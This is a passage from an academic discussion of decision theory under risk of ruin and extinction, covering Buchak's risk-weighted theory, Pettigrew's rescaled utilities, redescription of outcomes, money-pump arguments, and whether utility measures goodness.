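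Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that our choices affect which attitudes to risk future people will have. Suppose a woman can have a child now, who will have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and will grow up risk-averse. Or she can wait and have a different child, who is certain to have a satisfactory life but will grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice. Pettigrew could answer that all the populations we might create will be risk-averse, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt this and note that the puzzle returns if some are more risk-averse than others.

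Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes to risk doesn't support Pettigrew's method. He imagines two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have the usual Allais preferences. Under one policy, Afryea gets $1 million for certain and Beom-seok has a 10% chance of $5 million. Under the other, Afryea has a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, while Beom-seok has an 11% chance of $1 million. Both prefer the first policy. Mogensen arranges the lottery so that for every ticket, the two policies pay the same pair of prizes and differ only in who gets which. Total welfare is therefore the same under both, and Pettigrew's method, which applies a combined risk function to total welfare, is indifferent between them. The method thus permits choosing the second policy, which would hardly respect the two people's shared preference for the first.

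Pettigrew (2023), in *Utilitarianism and risk*, replies that we have to justify our choice of risk function to the people affected, not the decision that results from it. Utilitarianism specifies which outcomes are best but not how to pursue them under uncertainty, so other people's attitudes can settle that. Mogensen answers that every risk function gives a tie in his example, so citing the one that Afryea and Beom-seok share would not justify choosing against their wishes. This is a strong objection to requiring everyone to choose cautiously out of respect for others, but it doesn't affect Pettigrew's argument about donors who are risk-averse themselves.

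Mogensen's alternative applies each person's risk function to her own prospects and then adds up the results. He doesn't think this works for the long-run future either, because people who may never exist have no level of welfare in outcomes where they don't exist. One could instead calculate each person's prospects within each possible population, and then apply the risk function again across populations. But in an example that Mogensen credits to Timothy Luke Williamson, adding a person with a life worth living to one of three equally likely futures lowers an option's score from 6.67 to 4.56. This happens because two of the futures now have the same population, so the method discounts their better results twice.

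### Whether extinction is the cautious choice

Even a very risk-averse donor may have better options than hastening extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that she could work directly against what might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. If two projects reduce the probability of a miserable future equally, the one that makes better futures more likely is preferable to the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever her risk function. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, and the more realistic routes, such as war, climate change or dangerous artificial intelligence, could also leave survivors in a miserable world.

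Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede that risk-weighting weakens one of the usual reasons for delaying extinction, which is that our descendants might be able to prevent disasters elsewhere. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all civilisations become dystopias and a 70% chance that they all become utopias. On each planet, dystopia has utility −100, utopia 100 and extinction 0. With the risk function p², letting a civilisation continue has a risk-weighted expected utility of −2, so a risk-averse agent would rather end it. She can end ours now and let a civilisation on another planet continue, or she can wait, with a 50% chance that humanity will develop the means to end both.

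Ending our civilisation now scores −2, because the other planet's gamble goes ahead. Waiting gives her an even chance of stopping that gamble, which she considers worse than extinction, but it scores −15.5 because the possibility of ending both civilisations takes more weight from utopia than from dystopia. An expected utility maximiser who considered dystopia bad enough to value the other planet's gamble at −2 would value waiting at −1, and so would wait.

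## Redescribing outcomes so that expected utility fits

No utility function over ruin, safety and a win fits the choices of Buchak's risk-averse agent, but we can still treat her as an expected utility maximiser by redescribing the outcomes. If ruin after giving up certain safety counts as a different outcome from ruin that was likely anyway, the two can have different utilities, and her choices no longer conflict with expected utility. The third test for a reduction restricts this redescription because it requires outcomes that we can describe without mentioning the gamble they came from.

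### A utility function for every policy

If there is no limit on how we describe outcomes, any policy can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Suppose the saver obeys a 1% cap on the probability of ruin. Let an outcome be a complete history of the options she had, what she chose and how it turned out. We give utility 1 to every history in which she always obeys the cap and 0 to every other history. Obeying the cap then has an expected utility of 1, and any plan that might breach it has a lower one. The same method works for a saver who accepts only bets that breach the cap, or only bets offered on a Tuesday.

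AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its utility could be 1 if it does whatever it in fact does. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* points out that every object in the universe perfectly maximises a function of this kind. But we can assign these utilities only if we already know what the object will do, so they can't help us predict its behaviour.

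The comment suggests asking whether a utility function shortens the description of an agent's behaviour. The saver's exponential function does, because a single number determines whether she accepts each possible bet, but the 1-or-0 function for the cap doesn't, because defining it requires stating the cap first.

Some functions that assign 1 or 0 to whole histories are informative. The retired saver's function assigned 1 to every life in which she never went broke, and we could use it to calculate how much stock she should hold at each interest rate. Its values depended on what happened to her money, rather than on whether she followed the rule, as the trivial function's do.

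Any policy therefore maximises expected utility for some utility function, including the policy of someone who plays Cowen's double-or-nothing game until no Earth is left. This fact gives us no reason to think that the player and the saver disagree about values rather than about how to reason under risk.

### Policies and full rankings

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires a full ranking of the options, which compares even the rejected ones with one another. A policy only specifies which option to choose from each set. The 1-or-0 function assigns the same utility to every breach of the cap, whether the saver ran a 2% or a 90% chance of ruin. Most people who adopt a cap would consider the 90% breach much worse.

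The theorem also keeps the outcomes fixed, so a few utilities have to reproduce the saver's comparisons among infinitely many gambles. Gambles A and B and their coin-toss mixtures showed that no utilities can do this when the saver's comparisons follow a cap.

Expected utility agrees with the cap in both comparisons if we label each outcome with its gamble. We can give every outcome of a permitted gamble a utility equal to the gamble's average in dollars, and every outcome of a forbidden gamble a utility of −1. Gamble A, with its 1.5% chance of ruin, then scores −1, and B scores 110,000. The mixture containing A scores 148,500, and the mixture containing B scores 105,000.

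But independence no longer applies to these choices, because no two gambles share an outcome. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) object in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that such redescriptions save an axiom only by making it hold vacuously. They quote the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's 1968 complaint about a similar treatment of the Allais paradox: "no longer is zero the same as zero".

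Even with unlimited relabeling of outcomes, expected utility can't represent the full ranking that lexical priority for avoiding ruin produces. If two gambles have the same probability of ruin but different averages, the one with the higher average must get a higher score. Each probability of ruin therefore needs its own interval of scores, and these intervals can't overlap. Each interval would contain a different fraction, but there are more probabilities between 0 and 1 than there are fractions. So no assignment of scores to gambles can match the full ranking, although the 1-or-0 function still matches the policy.

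### Buchak's dilemma

Buchak had posed a dilemma for this kind of redescription before Pettigrew proposed his. If we divide outcomes finely and assign their utilities freely, we can attribute almost any utilities and any probabilities to the agent. In the labelled version of the cap, the utilities of gamble A's two outcomes only have to average −1. Ruin could have a utility of 1 million if winning $200,000 had a utility of about −15,229. If both outcomes have a utility of −1, the average is still −1 even if the saver thinks ruin is 90% likely.

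Such utilities also don't help us predict new choices. Pettigrew sets out his proposal in the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, where he explains that each labelled outcome belongs to only one gamble. We therefore learn nothing about the outcomes of a third gamble from how someone ranks two others.

We can instead describe outcomes coarsely, or describe them finely but restrict how we assign utilities to them. Buchak argued that in either case no consistent utility function fits her risk-averse agents.

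### Pettigrew's rescaled utilities

Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, claims that expected utility can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. He counts an outcome together with the gamble it came from, but doesn't assign the utilities freely. He starts with the utility of receiving the outcome for certain and multiplies it by

[*r*(chance of at least this much) − *r*(chance of more)] / (chance of exactly this much)

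where *r* is the agent's risk function. Buchak's formula changes how much weight an outcome gets. Pettigrew keeps the weight equal to the probability and changes the utility by the same proportion.

Buchak works through a gamble whose outcomes have utilities 3, 5 and 6, for an agent with the risk function p².

| Original utility | Probability | Chance of at least this much | Factor | New utility |
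|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 1 | (1 − 0.49)/0.3 = 1.7 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | (0.49 − 0.16)/0.3 = 1.1 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16/0.4 = 0.4 | 2.4 |

The expected value of the new utilities is 0.3 × 5.1 + 0.3 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 2.4 = 4.14. Buchak's formula, applied to the original utilities, gives the same value, 3 + 0.49 × 2 + 0.16 × 1 = 4.14. The gamble's ordinary expected utility is 4.8.

Pettigrew's post explains why a risk-averse agent might value outcomes this way. She values the worst outcome of a gamble more than the same outcome received as a sure thing, because the gamble guaranteed her at least that much and gave her a chance of more. She values the best outcome less than a sure gift of the same size, because she knows she was lucky to get it.

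Buchak had considered a similar method and rejected it because the new utilities of equally good outcomes depended on the order in which they were listed. Suppose the middle outcome in the table is really two outcomes, both with utility 5, and with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. If we list the likelier one first, its new utility is 6 and the other's is 4.5. If we list it second, its new utility is 5 and the other's is 6.5. Pettigrew combines equally good outcomes before calculating the factor, so both get 5.5. Buchak accepts that this answers her dilemma, since the utilities are now consistent and the agent's preferences determine her probabilities.

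### Buchak's reply

The best outcome in the table now has the lowest utility. If the new utilities express preferences, the agent prefers this gamble's worst outcome to its best, although she would choose the best if offered either for certain. Buchak grants that this result may not be devastating, because a labelled outcome includes the odds as well as the prize.

She thinks a more serious problem is that the new ranking depends on the original scale's zero point. Subtracting the same number from all the original utilities doesn't change the agent's preferences among gambles, but it reorders the new utilities.

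| Outcome | New utility, original scale | Scale lowered by 3 | Scale lowered by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 5.1 | 0 | −3.4 |
| Middle | 5.5 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Best | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The best outcome moves from last place to second and then to first. The preferences among gambles stay the same because the probability-weighted average of the factors in any gamble is 1. Lowering the scale by 3 therefore lowers every gamble's total by 3, but it lowers the three outcomes here by 5.1, 3.3 and 1.2.

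In the saver's 60% bet, suppose that her utility equals her wealth, so ruin has utility 0, and that her risk function is p². Rescaling lowers the utility of winning $200,000 to 120,000 and leaves ruin at 0, so she seems to think that the gamble spoils her winnings. If we first subtract 200,000 from every utility, rescaling leaves winning at 0 and lowers ruin from −200,000 to −320,000, so she seems to think that the gamble makes ruin worse. She refuses the bet either way, and none of her choices could show which description is right.

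Pettigrew could choose a fixed starting point, for instance by always giving ruin a utility of 0. That would produce a definite ranking, but the ranking would come from the convention rather than from anything about the saver. Buchak calls the new utility a "muddle" of two attitudes that her own theory separates. In her theory, the trade-offs an agent considers equal reveal her utilities, and the compensation she needs for a loss in an event of a given probability reveals her risk function.

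Pettigrew's redescription ranks all gambles as Buchak's rule does, and its underlying utilities and risk function stay fixed when the bets change. It fails the third test because the odds alone give the same prize different utilities in different gambles. Pettigrew would reject that test. He argues that the true outcome of choosing a safe option is £50 from the safe option, not just £50. He also cites the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that someone may reasonably consider a death she causes worse than the same death caused by someone else.

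Williams's example doesn't support the rescaling, however, because "I shot him" describes something that happened and can be said without mentioning probabilities. The factor of 0.6 that reduces the saver's winnings reflects only the odds.

### Broome on splitting outcomes

John Broome proposed a limit on redescription that depends on reasons. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) reconstructs the argument from Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991). In the example, Maurice prefers staying home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences form a circle and seem to violate transitivity. Maurice explains that staying home after turning down a mountaineering trip would make him look like a coward. If that is a different outcome from staying home after turning down Rome, the circle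 disappears.

Broome worried that if we can always redescribe outcomes, transitivity rules out no pattern of preferences. He proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, he suggested, we could distinguish outcomes as finely as we like but hold that rationality requires indifference between any two that give no reason for a preference.

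Both proposals require a judgement about which preferences are reasonable. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome argues that this is a problem for people who think no single preference is irrational but some combinations are. They can't forbid Maurice to distinguish two ways of staying home, or require him to be indifferent between them. By the same reasoning, they can't criticise any other pattern of choice.

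The common reply about ruin often relies on the view, which Broome attacks, that rationality requires only obeying the axioms and everything else is up to the agent's values. If Broome is right, defenders of the reply must either admit that the axioms rule out no ruin-averse policy or say which reasons for fearing a gamble are good ones.

The philosopher James Dreier thought Broome's limit too strict and suggested asking Maurice what he cares about. If Maurice had not noticed that his preferences were circular, they would be irrational, even if someone else could invent an excuse for them. Baccelli and Mongin also prefer to rely on what the agent actually prefers, but they doubt that people could answer such questions about complicated gambles. Mamou adds that people can make the same choices for different reasons. Someone else might choose as Maurice does because going to Rome when she could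 have stayed at home makes her homesick, and asking her about cowardice would not reveal that.

Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects every substantial limit on redescription. Suppose someone prefers *x* to *y* when rationality requires indifference, and would pay to get *x*. Under Broome's first proposal, *x* and *y* have the same utility, so she violates expected utility theory by paying. Schwarz thinks it makes more sense to say that she acts correctly on an irrational desire. He accepts that any behaviour then fits expected utility theory, and thinks it should, because one can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way.

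Schwarz's position is consistent. Like Broome's second proposal, it finds fault with the preference itself. But it doesn't help someone who wants to use expected utility to show that ruin-averse rules are acceptable, or that they differ only in the utility they assign to ruin.

### Surviving a reckless gamble

Suppose the saver takes gamble A and wins. She now has $200,000, and so does her neighbour, who was never at risk of losing anything. Whether their outcomes differ depends on what else is true of the two women. If the saver lay awake for a week waiting for the result, or if her bank now refuses to lend to her because she gambles, she has good reason to prefer her neighbour's history. Those differences pass Broome's test and the third test.

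Regret is less useful here than in the Allais paradox, where a common redescription distinguishes winning nothing with regret from winning nothing without it. If ruin means death or extinction, nobody is left to regret the gamble. Even in the Allais case the redescription is incomplete, because, as Baccelli and Mongin point out, people who choose the safe option should also feel regret when the gamble would have won. Using formal theories of regret and disappointment, they can preserve the axiom or reproduce the usual Allais choices, but not both.

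A more promising reason is that the saver put other people in danger. If her children depended on the money, she may reasonably prefer never having risked it to having risked it without loss. Exposing them to that risk is something she did to them, so Broome's test may allow a distinction that the third test forbids.

The simplest way to include this reason is for her to count every outcome of a gamble as worse by *K* times the gamble's probability of ruin, whether or not ruin occurs. This lowers the gamble's expected utility by the same amount. Lowering the utility of ruin itself by *K* has the same effect, so it leads her to the same choices without splitting any outcomes.

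To reproduce a 1% cap, her recklessness would have to not matter at all up to 1% and then matter more than any possible prize. For her to reject gamble A in favour of B, it must already cost her more than $87,000, and larger prizes require a higher cost. A law or a promise could create such a sharp line, since a bank that exceeds its legal limit has broken the law even if it survives. That would give the bank a reason to obey the limit, but it wouldn't give the regulator a reason to choose a cap over a penalty.

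Buchak's rule is harder to justify in this way. With the risk function p² and ruin at 0, Pettigrew's method multiplies the utility of surviving a gamble with a single prize by the chance of survival. Someone who survives a round of Russian roulette would value the rest of her life at five-sixths of what it would otherwise be worth. If she endangered nobody else and has since forgotten the gamble, it is hard to find a reason to prefer an equally good life without it. The two lives are then the same outcome by Broome's principle, so no utility function fits her preferences.

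A defender of Buchak can answer that a guaranteed minimum is worth having at the time of choice, so the agent's reason concerns the gamble rather than the life that follows it. If that is a good reason, the agent doesn't need to redescribe the outcomes, and she can be rational without maximising expected utility.

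## Whether rules without a utility function are incoherent

If a coherent policy is defined as one that obeys the four axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that every coherent way of avoiding ruin maximises expected utility. Under this definition, a cap on the probability of ruin, lexical priority for avoiding ruin and Buchak's risk-weighted rule are incoherent, because each breaks independence, continuity or both. This counts against people who follow these rules only if breaking the axioms is a mistake. People usually argue that it is a mistake because a dealer could take the rule-followers' money and give them nothing for it.

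### A cap before and after a coin toss

The saver capped her chance of ruin at 1%, so she chose gamble B, a sure $110,000, over gamble A, which offers $200,000 with a 1.5% chance of ruin. But if a coin toss first decided whether she got to choose, she planned to take A, because her overall chance of ruin was then 0.75%.

Suppose she holds a ticket that pays $100,000 on heads and $110,000 on tails. For $1,000, a dealer offers to replace the $110,000 with gamble A. The exchange raises her average from $105,000 to $147,500 and keeps her within the cap, so she pays. If the coin lands tails, she faces a 1.5% chance of ruin, which the cap forbids, so she pays another $1,000 to change A back into $110,000. She ends with $99,000 on heads or $108,000 on tails, but would have had $100,000 or $110,000 if she had not traded.

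She loses money because she is a *naive* chooser, who starts on whichever plan looks best now without asking whether she will carry it out. Buchak agrees that naive choice is irrational. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will do later, treats it as fixed, and refuses the first exchange because she knows she would later reverse it.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a scheme that catches sophisticated choosers too. In the saver's version, her ticket pays $100,000 on heads and gives her gamble A on tails. The dealer announces that on tails he will offer her $110,000 for the gamble. Before the toss, he offers to go away for $1,000. She knows that on tails she would sell, so refusing to pay leaves her with an average of $105,000. Paying leaves her with an average of $147,500 and a 0.75% chance of ruin, so she pays, and she would have paid up to $43,500. Whatever happens,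 she is $1,000 poorer than if she had refused to pay and then, on tails, turned down the $110,000.

The scheme works against any rule under which mixing two gambles with a third can reverse a strict preference, including Roumasset's rule for farmers and Buchak's rule. It doesn't work against the penalty rule, which obeys independence. *Money pumping*, a forum post, offers a proof that an agent who obeys the other axioms is immune to a weak kind of money pump if and only if she obeys independence.

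Independence also forbids turning a tie into a strict preference, as the rule of maximising the median did. The dealer's scheme doesn't rule this out by itself, so to extend the argument Gustafsson has to assume completeness, transitivity and the principle that making one possible result of a gamble worse makes the gamble worse.

Some agents who maximise expected utility are also open to a sure loss. Suppose an agent with linear utility holds a ticket for the St Petersburg game. After playing, she would trade whatever prize she won, plus one Earth, for a new ticket. She is then certain to end up with a ticket, as she began, but with one Earth fewer. Her preferences obey all four axioms for gambles with finitely many outcomes. Anyone who rejects the cap because a dealer could exploit it therefore has the same reason to reject unbounded utility.

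### Keeping to the plan

The saver can avoid losing money to the dealer by being *resolute*, which means choosing a plan at the start and following it. She refuses to pay the $1,000, and if the coin lands tails she keeps gamble A. But she then accepts a 1.5% chance of ruin that she would refuse if offered the same choice without the toss. Her only reason for accepting it is that the coin might have landed heads.

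Gustafsson's argument assumes *decision-tree separability*, the principle that what it is rational to do now depends only on what can still happen. Resolute choosers reject it. Gustafsson replies that if the saver still prefers the $110,000 when the coin lands tails, keeping the gamble means acting against her own preference. If adopting the plan changes that preference, she has given up the preference that caused the trouble, which suggests something was wrong with it. She might instead make it impossible in advance to take the $110,000, but the example doesn't give her that option. Or she might care about keeping to plans for its own sake, which Gustafsson compares to caring about sunk costs.

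What might have happened sometimes matters. The economist Mark Machina imagined a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. Without a coin toss, she would be indifferent about who gets the treat. But once she tosses a coin and it picks Abigail, she prefers to give it to Abigail, because Benjamin has already had a fair chance. The saver is risking only her own money, so fairness gives her no reason to consider what would have happened if she had tossed heads.

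Thoma gives resolute choice a better defence in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*. If a person's goals concern only outcomes, her preferences among gambles are only ways of pursuing those goals, so it can be rational to act against such a preference. The saver could say that she applies the cap to plans, and that the gamble was part of an acceptable plan. This makes her policy consistent, but she can no longer describe it as never taking more than a 1% chance of ruin.

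### Foreseeing the switch

Sophisticated choice doesn't require the saver to act against her preferences, but it can lead her to pay for things she could have had free. The philosopher R. A. Briggs raises this objection to Buchak's theory. The earlier example, with ruin at 0, safety at 1 and a win at 1.06, illustrates it. With the risk function p², guaranteed safety scored 1 and the bold option scored 0.9945, so the agent chose safety.

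Suppose that before choosing she can find out whether the 50% event, in which both options lead to safety, has happened. If it hasn't, the bold option offers a 98% chance of a win and a 2% chance of ruin, which scores 1.018, so she takes it. A sophisticated agent foresees this and refuses the information, even with a bonus worth 0.005, because the bold option plus the bonus scores only 0.9995, less than the 1 she gets from safety. Yet accepting both the information and the bonus, and then choosing safety, would have given her 1.005 for certain.

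Briggs concludes that the agent chooses a plan that is worse, whatever happens, than another one available to her. Buchak answers that the better plan isn't available, because the agent can't choose all of it at any one time. Her later self will take the bold option, and her present self can no more prevent this than make another person's choices. Briggs replies that a plan can be available to the agent without being available at any single time, since she only has to take each step when it comes.

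Buchak thinks the answer depends on what an agent is. If she is a series of selves, each deciding alone, each self does the best it can given what the others will do. The result is unfortunate, but none of the selves is irrational. Two people with conflicting aims can likewise reach an outcome that both dislike. If she is one agent who lasts through time, she can choose resolutely and take the bonus. Buchak sees no reason to combine sophisticated choice with the claim that the better plan is available.

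This answers the charge of inconsistency, but Buchak acknowledges that a risk-weighted agent can't both treat her future choices as fixed and hold that rationality applies to her as a whole over time. An expected utility maximiser can do both, because the plan she likes best now is made up of the choices she will like best later.

Briggs also objects that risk-weighted agents can't simplify a decision by evaluating its parts separately. An expected utility maximiser deciding whether to buy a frozen yogurt that may be cursed can value the cursed and uncursed cases separately. For a risk-weighted agent, the value of one part of a gamble may depend on the rest. Buchak shows that the agent can still separate the parts if everything in one is worse than everything in the other, which is true of cursed and uncursed yogurts but not of yogurts with and without a free topping. The objection therefore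 matters less for ruin, since an agent for whom ruin is the worst outcome can always consider it separately.

Philosophers still disagree about the independence axiom. Gustafsson uses a money pump to argue that the usual Allais preferences are irrational. Bottomley and Williamson (2023) argue in *Rational risk‐aversion* that expected utility theory forbids reasonable preferences, but they also criticize Buchak's alternative.

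### Pettigrew's accuracy argument

Pettigrew's argument for expected utility doesn't involve dealers. It treats the value that an agent gives an option as an estimate of how good the result will be. In Buchak's illustration, a bet on heads pays 100 or 0, a bet on tails pays the reverse, and not betting pays 50. An expected utility maximiser values all three at 50, while a risk-weighted agent with the risk function p² values the bets at 25 each. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 6,250 for the risk-weighted agent and 5,000 for the maximiser. Buchak replies that the risk-weighted agent still chooses sensibly by not betting. The agent also has no reason to accept a measure that counts errors about good and bad results equally, because she cares more about the bad ones. Buchak concedes that we then can't see her as trying to estimate values accurately in the ordinary sense.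 The argument has even less force against a cap, which sorts options into permitted and forbidden ones without estimating how good each will be.

### Whether continuity is a requirement of reason

Giving lexical priority to avoiding ruin violates continuity but not independence, and the dealer's scheme fails against it. Before a coin toss, the saver's probability of ruin and her expected wealth are each the average of their values after heads and after tails. Her best plan before the toss therefore consists of the choices she will prefer after it, so she has no reason to pay the dealer to go away.

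Gustafsson acknowledges that agents who break only continuity can escape every sure loss, and instead offers something close to a money pump. Suppose the saver has a ticket that pays $200,000, except for a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin. The dealer offers to remove that chance for $1,000. She pays, and would pay the same if the chance were one in a quadrillion. The dealer keeps the $1,000, and the chance that he has to do anything in return can be as small as he likes. Gustafsson proposes that a rational person wouldn't accept such a deal, but grants that this principle may be less plausible than the one against sure losses.

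The saver can answer that her money bought a smaller chance of ruin. If she thinks ruin is infinitely worse than losing money, $1,000 is a good price for any reduction. Gustafsson replies that she should then be willing to pay any finite sum, which seems fanatical, but accepts that an infinite difference in value might justify this. The argument therefore works only against people who don't think ruin is infinitely bad, and they had no reason to violate continuity.

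A stronger objection to lexical priority is that the saver would give up $90,000 to reduce her chance of ruin by one in a billion. Few people would endorse spending so much for so little safety, but her preferences can still be perfectly consistent.

### The period a cap covers

A 1% limit on the chance of ruin each year allows a 63% chance of ruin over a century. If the limit applies to each day, it allows a 97% chance of ruin over a year. To keep the risk over a century to 1%, the yearly limit would have to be about 0.01%.

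A saver who adopts a lifetime limit must also decide whether past risks count towards it. If they do, and she takes a 1% risk at 30 and survives, she can never take another. She must refuse risks that her neighbour, who has the same money and prospects but has never gambled, may accept.

If past risks don't count towards the limit, the limit resets every year. Each January the saver can plan to take a 1% risk that year and none afterwards, then make the same plan the next January. Each plan stays within the limit, but her lifetime risk keeps growing. This is the coin-toss problem over a lifetime, with a naive chooser who never carries out the risk-free part of her plan.

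Foresight leads to a different problem. Suppose she knows which year will be her last, and more risk always brings a higher average. In the last year she will use the whole 1%. The year before, she foresees this and has no room for any risk, and the same is true of every earlier year. A sophisticated saver therefore takes no risk until her last year, even if her best opportunities came when she was 30.

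A resolute saver does better because she can choose a plan for her whole life and use the 1% where it brings the most. She then makes only one real decision, so one fixed penalty for ruin might explain everything she does, although the penalty would have to be different if her opportunities were different.

### Single gambles and whole lives

Thoma argues that something similar happens to resolute agents who follow Buchak's theory. Her example is a colleague of Paul Samuelson's who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but said he would accept 100 such bets. The series has an average gain of $5,000 and less than a 0.5% chance of a loss. If he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series, no utility function over wealth fits both choices.

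The risk function p² does fit his choices, even if every dollar matters equally to him. He values a single bet at −$25 and 100 together at about $4,005, and he would refuse two bets but accept three. But people face small risks all their lives, so a resolute agent who plans ahead should treat each one as part of a long series. The longer the series, the closer his valuation per bet comes to the bet's expected value. Thoma concludes that for small stakes he should choose roughly as an expected utility maximiser would, and that he should have accepted the single bet.

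A defender of Buchak could let agents decide how many choices to consider together. Thoma objects that the theory then gives little guidance. Suppose someone can cycle to work, which always takes the same time, or take a train that may be early or late, with the same utilities as in the colleague's bet. She cycles if she plans two days at a time and takes the train if she plans three. Her choice changes although her risk function stays the same, so the function no longer describes a steady attitude to risk.

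Thoma's result is about small stakes, and risks of ruin don't average out in this way. With the risk function p², a single small chance of ruin gets about double weight. Suppose an agent with this function must take all of 100 gambles or none, each with a 0.1% chance of ruin, where ruin has utility 0. Her chance of surviving them all is 90.5%, which gets a weight of 81.9%. She accepts if success in all of them raises her utility by at least 22%, compared with 10.5% for an expected utility maximiser, so she is still about twice as cautious.

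Thoma and Weisberg (2017) argue in *Risk writ large* that the sure $1 million in the Allais paradox is itself a gamble over how the recipient's life will go, since she may still fall ill or lose it all in a lawsuit. Buchak's theory has to account for this, because grouping several outcomes together changes its recommendations.

Thoma and Weisberg give $0, $1 million and $5 million average utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and let each vary along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. With the risk function p², the sure million scores 0.887 and the gamble with a 1% chance of nothing scores 0.900. The agent takes the riskier option in both Allais choices, as an expected utility maximiser with these utilities would. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a slightly more cautious risk function restores the usual preferences, but the agent must be almost completely certain that a million dollars will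 leave her better off than she would have expected to be without it.

Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, answers that a bell curve is the wrong shape. A million dollars mainly makes the worst lives less likely, so its curve should have a long tail on the bad side, and the curve for $0 should have one on the good side. If the curves have these shapes and $5 million is worth only 1.3 times as much as $1 million, the usual preferences return at spreads of up to 0.17. She also argues that people should take thought experiments at face value. Someone considering the Allais choices isn't supposed to worry about lawsuits, just as someone considering the trolley problem isn't supposed to propose jumping onto the tracks.

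The second answer explains why the preferences seem reasonable, but real decisions about ruin do come with such complications. In the earlier example with ruin, safety and a win worth 1.06, the agent was cautious in one choice and bold in the other. If the utility of surviving follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of only 0.03, she is bold in both. With a win worth 1.045, she is again cautious in one and bold in the other, so the pattern that no utility function fits can still occur, but for a narrower range of prizes.

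## Whether the resulting utility function expresses values

Even a utility function that passes all three tests may not measure how good the outcomes are. Suppose Alice and Bob each receive Tyler Cowen's offer of a 51% chance of a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything. They agree that the second Earth would have as many lives as the first, that those lives would be just as good, and that two Earths would therefore be twice as good as one. Alice accepts, but Bob refuses and says he would need a 71% chance of the second Earth.

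If Bob obeys the four axioms, we can give extinction a utility of 0 and two Earths a utility of 1. One Earth then has a utility of 0.71 for Bob and 0.5 for Alice. According to the common reply about ruin, this shows that they have different values. That follows if utility measures goodness, because Bob must then think that the second Earth adds only about 41% as much good as the first, even if he denies it. But utility may only summarise what a person would choose, which depends on both how good they think the outcomes are and their attitude to risk. In that case Bob can agree with Alice about how good every outcome is.

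### Bernoulli's hypothesis

In *Lessons from economics*, Broome uses "Bernoulli's hypothesis" for the view that risk to a person's good is neither good nor bad in itself, so that utility measures goodness. Suppose the goodness of a day depends only on how many hours someone spends thinking about philosophy. Under the hypothesis, one hour for certain is as good as an even chance of two hours or none. Broome finds this implausible on its face, and suspects that economists accepted the hypothesis because they used "utility" both for wellbeing and for the numbers that represent preferences.

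Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't support the hypothesis, as Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951. We could square everyone's utilities, call the squares "utility", and say that people maximise the expected square root of utility. Squaring Bob's 0, 0.71 and 1 gives 0, 0.5 and 1, which are the values he claims to hold. Both descriptions fit the same choices, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either set of numbers as a measure of goodness.

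*What is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2016) recounts two older objections. John Watkins argued that someone who values every dollar equally might still turn down favourable bets because she dislikes gambling. Bengt Hansson imagined a professional gambler who won't exchange his only copy of a favourite book for an even chance of three copies or none. When a decision analyst calls him risk-averse, the gambler answers that he is used to risk but has little use for a second or third copy. Another person might refuse the exchange because she dislikes risk, and the two would have the same utility function.

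The same function can have many other explanations. *Welfare vs. Utility* (Dietrich 2026) describes four for any concave utility function, and the table applies them to Bob.

| Good added by the second Earth, compared with the first | Chance of winning at which expected good breaks even | Attitude to risk that would explain Bob's 71% |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 33% | Strong aversion |
| As much | 50% | Aversion |
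| 70% as much | 59% | Slight aversion |
| 41% as much | 71% | Neutrality |

Dietrich tries to separate goodness from risk attitude by assuming that a person's attitude to risks in welfare is the same at every level of welfare. Suppose Bob values every Earth equally and needs a 71% chance of success before he'll stake his only Earth to gain another. He should then also need 71% to stake one of ten, whereas someone who maximises the expected square root of the number of Earths would need only 51.3%. So if Bob's choices follow the square root, either his attitude to risk varies with his level of welfare or he doesn't value every Earth equally. The assumption alone doesn't determine how averse to risk he is.

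Some decision theorists answer that utility only represents choices, so the reasons behind them don't matter. Stefánsson and Bradley object that people also use utility to explain choices and to recommend policies, which requires values that exist before the choices. The answer is also incompatible with the common reply about ruin, because if Bob's utility function only represents his choices, it can't show that he and Alice disagree about how bad extinction is.

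### Broome's defence and Harsanyi's theorem

Despite his doubts, Broome thinks there is a serious argument for Bernoulli's hypothesis. It starts from the plausible idea that what makes one benefit larger than another is that it counts for more when we weigh the two against each other. Bob prefers one Earth for certain to an even chance of two or none, so losing the first Earth counts for more with him than gaining the second. We might conclude that the first adds more good. Broome considers this argument weak by itself, because Bob may simply object to the risk.

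A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 makes the argument stronger. It has three premises:

- The ranking of gambles by how good they are for each person obeys the axioms of expected utility.
- The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
- A gamble that is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else is better overall.

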